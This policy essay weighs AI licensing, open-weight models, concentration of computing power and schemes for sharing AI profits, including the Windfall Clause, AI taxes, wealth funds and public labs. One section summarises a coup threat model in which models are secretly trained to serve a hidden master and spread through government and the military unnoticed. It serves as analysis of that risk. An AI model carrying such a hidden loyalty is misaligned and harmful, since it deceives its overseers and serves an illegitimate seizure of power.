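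Using models from different companies may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. By the same formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes even very different forecasters wrong in the same direction. But the companies train their models on much of the same internet text, so some of their mistakes are likely to have a common cause.

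AI models already resemble one another, so licensing only a few firms would add less to shared mistakes than the drop in the number of companies suggests. It could do more to worsen interruptions that affect many users at once. When Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for 19 days in June 2026, its customers could turn to OpenAI, Google or an open model. With only one or two licensed suppliers, a similar order could have left many of them without a comparable model.

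### Seizing political power

A company that supplies most people's AI could influence politics without breaking any law. Kapoor and Narayanan compare chatbots to social media platforms. If a few developers decided what most chatbots would discuss, they would have great influence over which opinions people considered acceptable. The opinions the chatbots expressed could also change users' views on a massive scale.

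*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a more extreme danger. People who seize power have always needed help from many others, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. If AI systems could do this work, a few people might no longer need that help. The paper identifies three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person.
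- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody could train a model to serve a hidden master, and the model could then spread through the government and army without anyone noticing.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group could have sole use of systems that were far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Licensing most directly affects exclusive access, which it could make more likely by reducing the number of organisations with the strongest models. Licensing could make secret loyalties less likely if inspectors examined models for them. An unlicensed developer could train a model with a secret loyalty and publish it, and users would have no guarantee that anyone had checked it.

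Exclusive access is most dangerous when one group is far ahead. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so none has exclusive access to frontier abilities for long. A licensing law would preserve this competition if it licensed all of these companies, but would end it if it allowed only a single national project.

Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on history and on what future systems might do. The same is true of Bengio's argument about rogue AI. Anyone who wants to restrict models to prevent unprecedented disasters should therefore take the risk of a coup seriously too.

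Bengio writes that a few individuals in control of superhuman AI would have more power than anyone in history, and that this would contradict the principle of democracy. He also thinks concentrated power would make accidents more likely, because dictators have few people around them who can correct their mistakes and tend to care more about keeping power than about risks to everyone else. He warns that if one democracy held all the most advanced systems and then collapsed, all of humanity could be in danger.

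This is why Bengio wanted his network of non-profit laboratories to span several democracies. Governments would provide most of the money but would not control the laboratories, which would not be allowed to use AI to pursue military or economic dominance. A licence for three or four profit-making companies in one country would meet hardly any of these conditions. His concession therefore counts strongly against some forms of licensing, including those easiest to introduce now.

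### How many licence holders would be safest?

Bengio's formula for catastrophic risk covers deliberate misuse by anyone, including licence holders, but has no separate term for a seizure of power made easier by having few holders. The earlier calculation added a fixed 1% for this risk, but the chance should depend on the number of holders. Adding holders makes it harder for one to dominate the rest but creates more opportunities for misuse and accidents.

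Suppose again that each of N holders has a chance p of causing a catastrophe. Let d be the chance that a sole holder would use the system to seize power, and assume that with N independent holders this chance falls to d / N. While both risks are small, the total is about:

N × p + d / N

The table uses a p of one in a million and a d of 10%. Both figures are invented.

| Number of holders | Risk of misuse or accident | Risk of domination | Total risk |
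|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| 316 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.001% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.00001% | 63% |

An extra holder adds p to the first risk and takes about d / N² off the second. The total risk is lowest when these two amounts are equal, at N = √(d / p), which is 316 holders here. Cutting access from a million holders to a thousand makes everyone much safer, as Bengio says, but cutting it further to ten makes the total risk about nine times higher than at a thousand.

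The best number of licence holders depends heavily on the assumptions. If p is one in 10,000, the best number falls from 316 to 32. If d is also lowered to 0.1%, it falls to three. If p is one in 100 million and d is 10%, it rises to more than 3,000. Nobody has measured either quantity, so a regulator can't use the model to decide how many licences to grant. The best number also depends on how well the holders restrain one another. If the risk of domination falls with the square of their number, the best number in the original example is 58.

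People may also disagree about which outcome is worse. Someone who thinks a dictatorship would be half as bad as the catastrophes Bengio fears should halve the weight of d, which lowers the best number from 316 to 224.

The assumption of independence is probably the least realistic. Licensed companies in one country all answer to the same government, which might be able to take control of their models or order them to cooperate. If there is a 1% chance that the government would use the models to entrench itself, licensing more companies would do almost nothing to reduce that risk. In the example with 316 holders, it would raise the total from 0.06% to about 1.06%. Stronger limits on the government could reduce the risk, and so could comparable models in countries that government doesn't control.

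## Does publishing weights spread power?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no single company or government can decide who uses it. In the summer of 2026, leaders of the American technology industry argued publicly about how much power this takes away from the largest firms. Both sides said they opposed concentrated power, but they disagreed about whether to blame closed models or the enormous amount of hardware that advanced AI needs.

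### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

Twenty-five companies and organisations published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July, while officials in Washington were considering limits on Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Nvidia's copy lists Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face among the first signatories. The signatories argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced AI without training their own models, and let customers avoid being locked into one supplier. They accepted that nobody can recall published weights, but thought it riskier to depend on a few closed models.

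About 270 organisations had signed by August. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft shepherded the letter, while Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* says Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led it. Google and OpenAI joined a little late, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline.

Many of the signatories profit from free models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips needed to run them. Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computers, and Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to open models that other companies trained. OpenAI and Google have less obvious reasons to sign, since they mainly sell closed models, though both publish some open ones.

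Dario Amodei replied on 27 July. Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, he wrote, and open models without dangerous abilities are "a public good". He asked for three other measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stop the smuggling of chips.
- It should act against distillation on an industrial scale, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their own chips would allow.
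- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety tests before release. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control, but he didn't accept that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology.

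Anthropic's measures could still leave the public with fewer strong open models. Most of the best ones come from China, and the first two measures are meant to slow Chinese developers. The third would effectively ban some models if the law blocked the release of any that failed. Safety concerns might justify all three, but they would also weaken competitors that undercut Anthropic's prices.

Distillation is the hardest of these to regulate without hurting other companies. The signatories called it a widely used technique and asked the government to target only unlawful copying, and Amodei also wanted targeted rules. Penalizing the company that copied a model would leave users of the copy alone, but treating the resulting weights as stolen property could affect every start-up that had built on them. David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI adviser, warned that calling Chinese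 models tainted would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026).

### "A DMV for AI"

The argument resumed in August after the investor Gavin Baker appeared on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

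Amodei answered Baker on X on 15 August. He disputed that the choice was between regulation that concentrates AI in a few companies and distributing it widely. He wrote that AI tends to concentrate power "structurally", mainly because of scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers use more computing power. In his view, open weights help a little, but they shift power towards "those with the most compute and chips". He thought fair institutions could do more, and compared them with courts, which protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

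Sacks replied that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and are known for long queues. He wrote that models would wait in line for approval while China would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn points out that some Chinese rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones. According to Sacks, Amodei considered frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies considered it "too powerful to centralize". In September Sacks said that product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

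Amodei's comparison with courts depends on institutions that people trust. In the same exchange, he said that ordinary people don't trust companies, governments or the technology industry (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). His own company had recently had to obey an unexplained government order.

He also wrote that Anthropic designs its proposals to slow the leading developers and help smaller ones. That is true of California's SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from its main duties. It is less clearly true of the compute threshold of 10^25 operations that Anthropic now recommends. Sacks objected on 30 November that this threshold would burden smaller developers and favour richer ones (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour, a training run of that size costs about $14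 million, which many start-ups can raise. A law could avoid the problem by combining the threshold with a revenue exemption.

Sacks and Amodei were partly talking about different kinds of power. Someone can have the power to run a model, modify it, train the next one or profit from it, and publishing the weights affects each of these powers differently.

### Running a model

Anyone with suitable machines can run an open model, so users can switch hosts if theirs raises its prices or refuses to serve them.

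Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Amodei described the companies with the most computing power as roughly the frontier laboratories and perhaps hardware providers, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025.

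The five largest owners of AI computing capacity can't easily stop other people from running an open model. Others own the remaining 29%, about 4.6 million H100 equivalents. If one copy of a very large model needed 100 of them, that hardware could run 46,000 copies at once. Most of it is presumably in use, but a hospital or ministry that needs a single copy has many possible suppliers.

Amodei's argument is much stronger when the number of copies matters. Suppose a company with a million chips and a university with 100 download the same model, and each copy needs 100 chips to run. If each copy can do the work of a programmer or scientist, the company gets the work of 10,000 people and the university gets the work of one.

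Mark Zuckerberg told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people raise. But his 2024 argument that open models are safe relied partly on governments and large institutions having more computing power than attackers, so it assumed that publishing weights would leave power unequal.

### Modifying a model

Open weights most clearly spread the power to modify a model. Developers of closed models may let customers fine-tune them, but only on the developers' terms. Sacks said that two American companies, the coding start-up Cursor and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines, had taken Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on their own data. Neither had to pay for the original training or send data to China.

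People who modify a model still inherit many of its developer's choices. In *Open (For Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) point out that developers make important "editorial" decisions when they build a model from scratch, and that open weights don't let outsiders take part in them. Fine-tuning can change some of the results of those decisions, but users may not know what to look for if the developer hasn't published the training data.

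Much of a model's behaviour now also depends on the harness, the software around it that determines what it can see, remember and do. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, observes that one developer could use an open model for a telephone scam while another uses the same model for a nurses' advice line. Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the July letter. He thinks power is moving from models to harnesses, and that the big laboratories are making theirs hard to leave. He compares this to a farmer owning a tractor while the manufacturer controls its software.

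In one case from Mozilla's research, an independent harness beat a laboratory's own by almost 22 percentage points on a coding test. Within two months the laboratory had tailored its harness to its latest model and overtaken the best independent one, according to Shrivastava (2026) in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. A company that controls both the model and the harness can tailor one to the other before anyone else sees the new model. Publishing the weights would let outsiders do the same work, but they would start later.

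### Training the next model

Published weights give a newcomer a cheaper starting point, but the newcomer still needs data, skilled staff and computing power. Widder and colleagues found that even the most open projects, which publish their data and code, usually rent computers from large technology companies. The signatories of the July letter asked the government to expand access to computing and invest in shared datasets, which would be unnecessary if weights alone were enough.

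A developer can reach the frontier without owning chips, as Anthropic and OpenAI have, but it must be able to afford to rent them. This gives cloud companies influence over their customers, some of which are also competitors. Google, for example, develops its own models and rents computers to other developers. Publishing weights doesn't reduce this influence, because a company that trains an open model needs the same machines.

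Computing power alone isn't decisive, though. Moonshot and DeepSeek have come close to the frontier with far fewer chips than the leading American companies. Their published models have given other companies a better starting point than any closed American model offers. Open weights therefore spread some of the power to train new models, mainly to organisations that already have money and expertise.

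### Who earns the money?

Mozilla reported in July 2026 that open models accounted for roughly a third of AI use but only 4% of revenue. Krikorian called this gap "the prize" in the dispute over openness.

The figures for open models' share of revenue (about 4%) and share of use (nearly a third) come from different periods. According to Shrivastava, open models earned about 4% of revenue between May and September 2025, when they accounted for about a fifth of use. Their share of use approached a third only later that year. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* correctly pairs the 4% with 20% of use.

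Both figures describe OpenRouter, a service through which developers can buy access to many different models. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models there received 80% of the tokens and over 95% of the revenue, at about six times the price of open models. If open models have a share s of the tokens and closed tokens cost six times as much, the open models' share of revenue is:

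s / (s + 6 × (1 − s))

For a 20% share of tokens, this gives exactly 4%. The table applies the formula to later figures, including the investor Tunguz's estimate in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, on the assumption that the sixfold price difference stayed the same.

| Period | Open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter | Implied share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | 20% | 4% |
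| Late 2025 | About 33% | 8% |
| Mid-July 2026 | 69% | 27% |

Open models probably now earn much more than 4% of the revenue on OpenRouter. But OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market in Nagle and Yue's study, and its customers can switch models unusually easily. Its data leave out both subscriptions to services such as ChatGPT and open models that people run on their own machines. Token counts favour open models, because developers often use these models for long coding tasks. Google led OpenRouter by number of requests, with 28.7%, and Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 20%.

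Open models can spread the benefits of AI even if they earn a low share of revenue. If a school pays $1 for what used to cost $6, the industry loses $5 in revenue and the school keeps it. The analyst behind Interconnects expects open models to create more value overall than closed ones, but expects that value to be shared among many companies. Low revenue is a bigger problem for whoever has to pay for the next open model.

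### Who pays for open releases?

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from Hugging Face to study why developers publish models. They estimated that the immediate benefits covered less than half of the costs, and so concluded that companies were acting mostly for longer-term reasons.

Companies publish weights for different reasons. Hugging Face (2026) reports that large technology companies are publishing more and that Nvidia has become the strongest contributor. Nvidia can treat a free model as advertising for its chips. Chinese companies need fewer chips of their own when they publish, and they gain developers around the world who depend on their models.

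Users of open models depend on a few rich companies to release new versions, and Meta and Alibaba have already held back some of their strongest models. Users can keep the model they have, which is an advantage over a subscription, but it will gradually fall behind.

### Can openness entrench large firms?

Widder and colleagues argued in 2023 that open AI could strengthen the companies it was supposed to challenge. When a large company publishes a model or programming tool, outside developers find faults, write additions and learn to use it. The company gets this work free and can include the improvements in its own products. If enough people adopt its tools, they become the standard, and newcomers have to make their products compatible with them. Successful applications also need more computing power as they grow, and the same group of companies often supplies it.

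They were also suspicious of the politics, because large technology companies were lobbying in Europe for broad exemptions for open-source AI on the ground that it increased competition with those same companies. The trio's later article in *Nature*, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), noted that powerful groups were using claims about openness either to promote it as good for democracy or to attack it as unsafe. The July 2026 dispute fits this description well.

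Evidence since 2023 supports part of their argument. Open models improved greatly between early 2024 and the end of 2025, but this didn't prevent the five largest owners' share of computing power from growing by eight percentage points. Openness may not have caused that growth.

So far, openness has disrupted the leading model developers more than the companies that own the computers. Meta was the leading publisher of open models when Widder and colleagues wrote, but it lost that lead as developers moved to models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies, partly because switching between open models is fairly easy. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models went from a small fraction of use on OpenRouter in March 2026 to more than half by the summer.

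### Prices and dependence

Defenders of open models reply that even people who never use one benefit from the competition. Nagle (2025), in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, calls open models a "competitive floor that disciplines pricing". Several hosts can offer the same open model, so none can charge much more than its costs. The developer of a closed model has to offer something better to charge more.

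By Mozilla's figures, the cost of running a model about as good as GPT-4 fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in the three years to 2026, or about 3.7-fold a year. Mozilla gives much of the credit to Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek, which forced competitors to respond in 2024. But better algorithms and chips would have cut costs substantially without any open models, and nobody has reliably measured how much each cause contributed.

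Nagle and Yue estimated that if open models disappeared, customers would spend $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year, at most a few per cent of the market. This estimate excludes any rise in the price of closed models, which could have a larger effect. They also estimated that customers could save $24.8 billion a year by switching whenever an open model was cheaper and did better on standard tests. They extrapolated both figures from OpenRouter to the whole market. Nagle advises the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software and signed the July letter.

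Many customers have reasons not to switch. They may trust a familiar supplier, want contractual guarantees or have built their work around how one model behaves. Mozilla found that 51% of organisations that adopted open models got them into regular use, compared with 63% for closed ones. The gap was wider among companies with more than 1,000 employees, at 57% and 73%, because large companies can more easily buy technical support for closed models. Organisations gain less from the legal freedom to run a model if they lack the staff to do it.

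Governments care more about dependence on foreign suppliers than about price. After the United States cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the British government began assessing how losing access to the best American models would affect the economy, according to a Financial Times report that Kahn cites. An open model protects a country from such a cutoff, but the country still has to import chips and wait for foreign companies to publish better models.

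India is trying to reduce the hardware problem by offering developers 38,231 graphics chips at about 40% below market rates. At 100 chips per copy, they could run about 380 copies of a very large open model, which would be useful to ministries and hospitals. But even if all the chips were as fast as an H100, together they would have less than 1% of Google's computing power.

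## How could licensed organisations share the benefits with the public?

In his FAQ, Bengio argues that everyone should eventually profit from advanced AI, but that this "does not mean that everyone would be allowed to own it". He relies on strong democratic institutions to redistribute the profits, but doesn't say how large the public's share should be, who would pay it or what form it would take.

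The public would give up the chance to download and modify the strongest models in exchange for a claim on what those models produce. The closest precedent for this bargain is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Most of the countries that joined promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and countries that already had the technology promised to help. The ban on new weapons is precise and inspectors check compliance, but the promises made in return are vague. The treaty also commits the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, and many countries without nuclear weapons complain that those powers have done too little. An AI law that set exact limits on access but relied on the goodwill of licensed organisations to share the benefits would invite similar complaints.

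Some reasons to share AI profits would apply even if anyone could download every model. *Democratising AI* (2023) lists easing the harm from job losses, preventing greater inequality between countries and compensating the people whose work trained the models. The American tax and shareholding plans of 2026 are mostly based on such reasons, and they don't make payment a condition of holding a restricted model.

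### The Windfall Clause

A company could promise a share of its profits by contract, without a new law. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit, long before they earn extreme profits, to donating part of them. The donation rate would rise in brackets, like income tax rates, as a company's profits grew as a share of the world economy.

The table applies their illustrative rates to two companies. One is their imagined company, which earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The other is Alphabet, Google's parent company, in the year to June 2026.

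| Profits as a share of the world economy | Share donated | Alphabet pays | Imagined company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1.2 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $0 | $464 billion |
| Over 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$1.2 billion** | **$488 billion** |

Alphabet made about $244 billion in profit that year. This is the sum of quarterly profits of $35.0 billion from AP's *Alphabet* (2025), $34.5 billion from RNA News' *Google parent earnings beat projections amid plans to invest deeply in AI*, $62.6 billion from Capital Brief and about $112 billion implied by the per-share figures in Fortune (2026). The world economy is about $123 trillion, so the first $123 billion is exempt and Alphabet would donate 1% of the rest. The donation would be half a per cent of its profits, or about 15 cents for each person in the world.

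Even this small sum depends on investment gains. Fortune attributes $77.1 billion of Alphabet's profit last quarter to such gains, mainly on its stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX. Without them, Alphabet would owe about $440 million. O'Keefe and colleagues meant the first payments to be small, so that companies could show their commitment and test the system before a real windfall.

They also estimated that signing in 2019 would have an expected cost of about $650 million for a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. Applying their 10% discount rate to payments that start in 2060 gives closer to $1 billion, but a large company could afford either sum. They argue that American company law would allow the promise because courts judge such decisions by what directors could expect at the time. A leading developer that signed today would be giving away much more, because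 it has a better chance of a windfall and less time to wait for it, so the cheapest time to get signatures has probably passed.

A company could also avoid most of its payment by splitting up. If ten companies each made $500 billion in profit in 2060, they would owe about $23 billion in total, while a single company with the same total profit would owe $488 billion. Competition between independent firms would reduce the donations in the same way, though customers might then gain from lower prices. The clause therefore raises the most money when a few licensed firms dominate, which makes it a reasonable addition to a strict licensing system.

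Companies can also change limits they set voluntarily. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its non-profit parent. It removed the caps in October 2025 and gave the non-profit ordinary shares worth about 26% of the company. The non-profit may still become extremely rich, and two state attorneys general reviewed the change, but the public had no contract it could enforce. A regulator could solve this by requiring the clause as a condition of a licence. The clause would then work much like a tax, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be the better policy. They preferred a contract partly because it needs the agreement of a few companies instead of a political majority.

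### Taxes on AI companies

Several members of Congress proposed taxes on AI companies in 2026. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would charge major AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever raised more. The rates would rise if unemployment exceeded 5%. The money would create jobs in areas such as housing construction, childcare and elder care. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use. Amodei has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models, although he said it was against his economic interest.

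A 3% tax would raise $3 billion from every $100 billion of AI revenue, or about $9 for each American. The House bill's token test could matter if access became more restricted, because a company that kept its best model for its own research would have no sales from it to tax, but the model would still process tokens. How much the company paid would depend on how the tax authority valued those unsold tokens.

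Companies can pass a tax on revenue to their customers. A school that now pays $1,000 a year for AI might pay $1,030, so some of the people the tax was meant to help would be paying for it. A tax on profits is harder to pass on, but companies can often avoid it by moving profits abroad.

Tying the rate to unemployment makes sense if the aim is to help people who lose their jobs. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly reserves basic income, wealth funds and equity sharing for a future with unprecedented unemployment. But people would lose access to a restricted model as soon as the restriction began. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (August 2026) found no evidence of widespread job losses from AI up to July. Under a scheme linked to unemployment, the public could accept restrictions for years before receiving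 much in return.

### Public shareholdings and wealth funds

A government could take shares instead of cash. Senator Sanders, an independent from Vermont, argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI companies built their models on humanity's collective knowledge and so owe the public part of the wealth. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50% tax, which companies would pay in stock, and put the shares in a public fund.

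A company with 100 shares, for example, could issue another 100 and give them to the fund. The existing owners would then hold half the company, and no cash would leave it. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, including those that run data centres or make robots. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them, and the government would take half of the AI part only. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the fund.

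Sanders expects the fund to be worth nearly $7 trillion, AP (2026) reported. Paying out 5% of it each year would come to $350 billion, or about $1,000 per American. A 3% tax on AI revenue would pay everyone as much only if that revenue were more than $11 trillion a year.

It is unclear where the $350 billion would come from. Axios points out that the bill bars the fund from selling its shares, and large technology companies usually pay out less than 1% of their share price in dividends. At 1%, the fund would earn $70 billion, enough for about $200 per person. LPE Project, which published a defence of taxing AI companies in stock, suggests that a fund could regularly sell some shares or let the government borrow against them. Sales would provide the cash but gradually reduce the public's holding.

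Many Americans already own part of these companies through their pensions. Eight technology companies with significant AI businesses make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the government took half of all eight companies, a saver with $100,000 in an index fund could lose about $20,000 and then receive $1,000 a year. The real loss would probably be smaller because the bill covers only the AI parts. People without savings would lose nothing, so the plan would help them most. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some public pension funds are also about to profit from Anthropic without any new law.

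The industry itself has offered much less. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in an April 2026 policy paper, which critics called a cover for "regulatory nihilism" (Goldman, 2026). In the summer, Altman suggested that leading developers each give 5% of their shares. OpenAI's 5% would have been worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation, Morin (2026) calculates. If the fund paid out 5% of that a year, each American would get about $6. President Trump was also exploring a public stake in AI companies. Reuters' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026) describes the options as board seats, targeted taxes or federal funding in exchange for shares. As of December 2026, the United States has no such fund.

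### When the government profits from the firms it regulates

Tom's Hardware noted that Altman's idea of giving the government shares in OpenAI became public days after Washington delayed the release of one of the company's models. There is no evidence that OpenAI offered the shares to get better treatment, but a gift from a company to its regulator creates a conflict of interest. A government that owned part of a licensed firm would lose money if it withdrew the firm's licence, delayed a model or licensed a strong competitor.

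In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) agree with the bill's aims. They don't reject public shareholdings outright, but they think taxes would work better, partly because owning shares gives the government a reason to want AI companies to grow. They argue that Norway's dependence on oil companies has made its government slower to act on climate change. A tax on revenue creates the same incentive, though it is weaker with a 3% tax than with half of the shares.

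PYMNTS's *Congress Weighs Public Stake in AI’s Potential Wealth Boom* reports that the United States government has already negotiated shares of companies' revenue in exchange for permission to export. An official who decides whether an export is safe should not have to consider how much the Treasury would earn from approving it.

Senator Sanders cites Norway's fund, now worth more than $2 trillion, as a model, but it differs from his plan in a useful way. Norway taxes oil profits at 78%, also earns money from the state's own oil interests, and invests the fund's money in thousands of companies abroad, so the fund's value doesn't depend mainly on Norwegian oil. A government could similarly tax the licensed AI firms and invest the proceeds across the whole economy. This would protect the public if AI shares crashed, whereas a fund made up of AI shares would lose value, possibly just as newly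 unemployed people needed the money.

Separating income from control would reduce the conflict further. Shares without votes would give the public money but no influence over the company. The US government has done the reverse with U.S. Steel, holding a "golden share" with special rights over the company's decisions. The senator's plan combines money and votes in one fund, so commissioners might have to choose between a safer model and a larger dividend.

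### Publicly funded laboratories

A dividend can pay household bills, but it doesn't let a hospital run a frontier model on its own machines or give anyone a say in what a model refuses to do. A public laboratory could provide some of these benefits. Bengio suggests a combination of the International Atomic Energy Agency and CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European governments founded in 1954 to do research none of them could easily afford alone. Each member contributes roughly in proportion to its national income, and CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. In 1993, CERN gave away the software behind the World Wide Web.

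Bengio's laboratory could not follow this example completely, because he wants the code and weights of dangerous systems kept secret. It could still publish what it achieved with them. If a secret model helped to design a vaccine, the laboratory could release the formula for any manufacturer to use, so that patients everywhere could benefit from work that taxpayers had funded. The public would have to trust the laboratory because outsiders couldn't inspect its research, so its governance would matter more than CERN's.

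Cost is a larger obstacle. The Congressional Research Service cites a projection that AI investment in the United States will reach nearly $600 billion in 2026, or about $1.6 billion a day. The table compares this with several public projects.

| Public project | Approximate cost | Equivalent American AI investment |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, a British research supercomputer | £225 million ($300 million) | 4 hours |
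| Britain's sovereign AI venture fund | £500 million ($675 million) | 10 hours |
| CERN's annual budget | Over 1 billion Swiss francs | About 1 day |
| The US Genesis Mission, which brings AI into government science | Over $5 billion | 3 days |

These projects do different things, and some spread their costs over several years. Mintz's *AI* (2026), a law firm's report on Washington, describes the Genesis figure as a commitment across more than 15 federal agencies. None of the projects is funding a public competitor to the leading American models. A laboratory with CERN's budget could not fund one either if a new frontier model costs several billion dollars to develop.

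A government could build a more modest model. Swiss public researchers trained one, Apertus, on an existing public supercomputer with appropriately licensed data. Sanders and Schneier admit that it doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance, but praise its transparency and respect for copyright. They want governments to offer a "public option", a publicly run model that private companies would have to match or beat to win customers. This would push companies to lower prices and improve privacy for ordinary tasks, such as answering questions about taxes, but would put little pressure on a licensed firm whose customers needed frontier abilities.

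### Public computing power and subsidised use

Governments can also pay for computers and let others decide what to run on them. Researchers typically apply with a project description, and a panel awards them time on a shared computer. The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in January 2024, gives American researchers access to government computers and to computing that companies donate. The European Union supports "AI factories", which offer start-ups and scientists advice and access to supercomputers. California's SB 53 created a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and India subsidises chip rental.

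The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. At 100 chips per copy, it could run about 54 copies of a very large model. Those copies would be useful for research but far too few to serve a country's schools or hospitals.

Restriction would make public computers less useful to researchers, who couldn't load the strongest models onto them and would have to use weaker open models or train their own. A licence could require a developer to install its model on a secure public computer, where approved researchers could use it without copying the weights. Each additional site would give thieves another target, so the public computer would need security as good as the developer's own.

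A licence could instead require companies to set aside part of their own computing capacity. If a firm with a million chips reserved 2%, it would provide 20,000, nearly four times as many as Isambard-AI has. The firm would pay, and hospitals, universities or small businesses would use the chips free or cheaply. Voluntary schemes are much smaller. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for work on its policy ideas. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use to the organisations it chose for Project Glasswing.

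Credits cost a company less than their advertised value, and they attract users who may later find it hard to leave. The company may also favour projects that make it look good. A government could avoid some of these problems by giving people vouchers that any licensed supplier had to accept. But with only one or two suppliers, vouchers would mostly send public money to the firms that the restriction already protects.

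### Sharing code among licence holders

A "regulated source" system would require licence holders to share their code and technical knowledge with one another. A publicly accountable regulator would publish standards for safety and competence. Any organisation that met them could use what the others had developed, but everyone else would remain excluded. The public would benefit indirectly, through lower prices and possibly a slower race to develop AI, since a company has less reason to rush if it must share the results with its rivals.

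Critics object that this would centralise AI more than closed development does, because a company can now write and keep its own code without permission. Supporters reply that if the standards were attainable, more organisations would have frontier knowledge than have it today. Either side could be right, depending on the rules. Five licence holders who shared everything might give the public less choice than twenty competing companies would, but fifty might give it more.

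Sharing methods also makes the best ones more likely to be stolen. Suppose ten companies each have a 2% chance per year of losing their secrets. The best company's methods have a 2% chance of leaking if only that company has them, and about an 18% chance if all ten do. Companies might also spend less on research if they had to give the results away. The regulator could let them charge a fee, but would then have to decide what each discovery was worth.

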